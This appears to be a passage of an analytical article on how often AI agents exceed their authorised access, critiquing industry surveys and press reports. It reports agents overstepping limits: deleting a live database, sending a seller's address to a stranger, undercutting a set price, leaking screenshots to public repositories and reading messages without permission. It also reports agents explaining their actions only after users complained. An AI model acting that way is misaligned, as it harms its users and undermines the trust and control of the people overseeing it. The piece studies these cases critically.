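1Password, the password manager company, surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports that 71% said their agents could reach sensitive information. At about four in ten organisations, agents reached data they weren't approved to access. Among developers, 40% gave agents persistent access, which is good evidence that such access is common in companies as well as among individual users.

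Other findings are harder to interpret. Respondents said agents had touched about twice as much data as anyone had approved, but some also complained that their companies barely logged what non-human accounts did. Without such logs, a company can only guess how much data its agents have touched. A third of the developers who used agents reported a security incident at their company tied to "overprivileged non-human identities", which can include ordinary automated accounts as well as AI agents.

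Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope at their company. Of those, 29.2% reported a measurable effect, such as exposed data or lost money, which is about 19% of the whole sample. Although 48.5% were very confident that their agents had only the access they needed, only 32.7% gave agents the least privilege necessary, so at least 15.8% were very confident without following that practice.

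The firm argues in its report that standing permissions gradually diverge from what each task needs, and that this gap is the "direct mechanism" behind the 65%. That is plausible, but a comparison of companies with narrow permissions and otherwise similar companies with broad ones would support it much better than the 65% figure does.

Both sponsors have products to sell. 1Password is building software that links each credential to a particular agent and to the person who authorised it. Jason Meller, its vice president of product, argues that whoever gives an agent access should answer for what the agent does with it. This may be a sensible rule about responsibility even if the person never wanted the agent to use most of that access. The initial permission rule for borrowed cars is similar.

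### Why none of this gives a rate

The 65% is the share of companies where an agent exceeded its intended scope at least once, so it depends heavily on how much each company uses agents. If every company had run 10 tasks, each with the same independent risk, a 10% chance of overstepping per task would produce the 65%. If each had run 1,000, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough. Some of the companies were only evaluating agents, and each respondent interpreted "intended scope" for themselves.

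Publicised incidents don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that Glow, a security firm, found the screenshots in public code repositories. Coding agents had put them there because reviewers couldn't otherwise see them beside proposed changes to private code. The total is large and the mistake is clearly real, but Glow could count only the screenshots it found, not the agents that faced the same problem and kept the images private.

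People are also more likely to report an incident if it is harmful or strange. Robb reviews technology for an audience and had tried Muse partly as an experiment. IT之家 reports three million downloads of the app. Other users may have had similar trouble or been delighted with a quick sale, but most would have had little reason to tell a journalist either way. An agent that quietly reads a private letter is especially unlikely to make the news, because its user may never find out. Mint reports that by May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Such collections are useful for designing tests, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did with AuthorizationBench, but the number of incidents in them mostly reflects what people noticed and chose to publish.

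Reports can differ even on basic facts. NDTV Profit, working from Robb's screenshots, says he listed the keyboard for CA$15, while Mint says Muse accepted a $600 offer for it.

### What users say afterwards

Robb first objected that he had never approved sharing his address. After going through the logs with Meta, he added that he had chosen "Allow Always" for messages to buyers, SMARTmania reports. He may have been honest both times. When he clicked, he may have had no view about whether the agent could send his address to a stranger, and formed one only when he learned that a stranger had been at his door.

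Once we know how an agent's action turned out, we can easily mistake what the user wishes afterwards for what they wanted beforehand. If Usman had paid the full price and found Robb at home, Robb might have recommended Muse to his followers, although he would have given Muse the same permission. PocketOS is an easier case, because almost nobody would want an agent to delete a live database. But if the agent had fixed the problem by using the same token to delete an unused test volume, Crane might have been pleased, or might never have asked which token it used.

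Evidence from before the outcome is therefore more reliable. Robb had set a minimum price for another item he was selling, and Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less, according to the Los Angeles Times. The minimum shows that he wanted to control that item's price before anything went wrong, which makes his claim about the keyboard more believable. Crane's safety rules also predate the deletion. His statement that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do is plausible, but he made it after losing the data.

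An agent's own explanation has a similar weakness, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with what it did. Crane describes the PocketOS agent's message as a confession, and Muse told Robb that it had mistaken two of his settings for permission to send his address. Both agents wrote these explanations after their users complained. The OpenAI model's remark about abandoned funds is better evidence because the model wrote it before spending them, though reasoning written beforehand may also be incomplete.

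Users and developers sometimes disagree about what access the user granted. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including his messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson replied that this is possible only if a user turns on two separate settings, and Aten says he turned on neither. A dated record of his settings would be better evidence than his memory or Meta's description of how the software should work.
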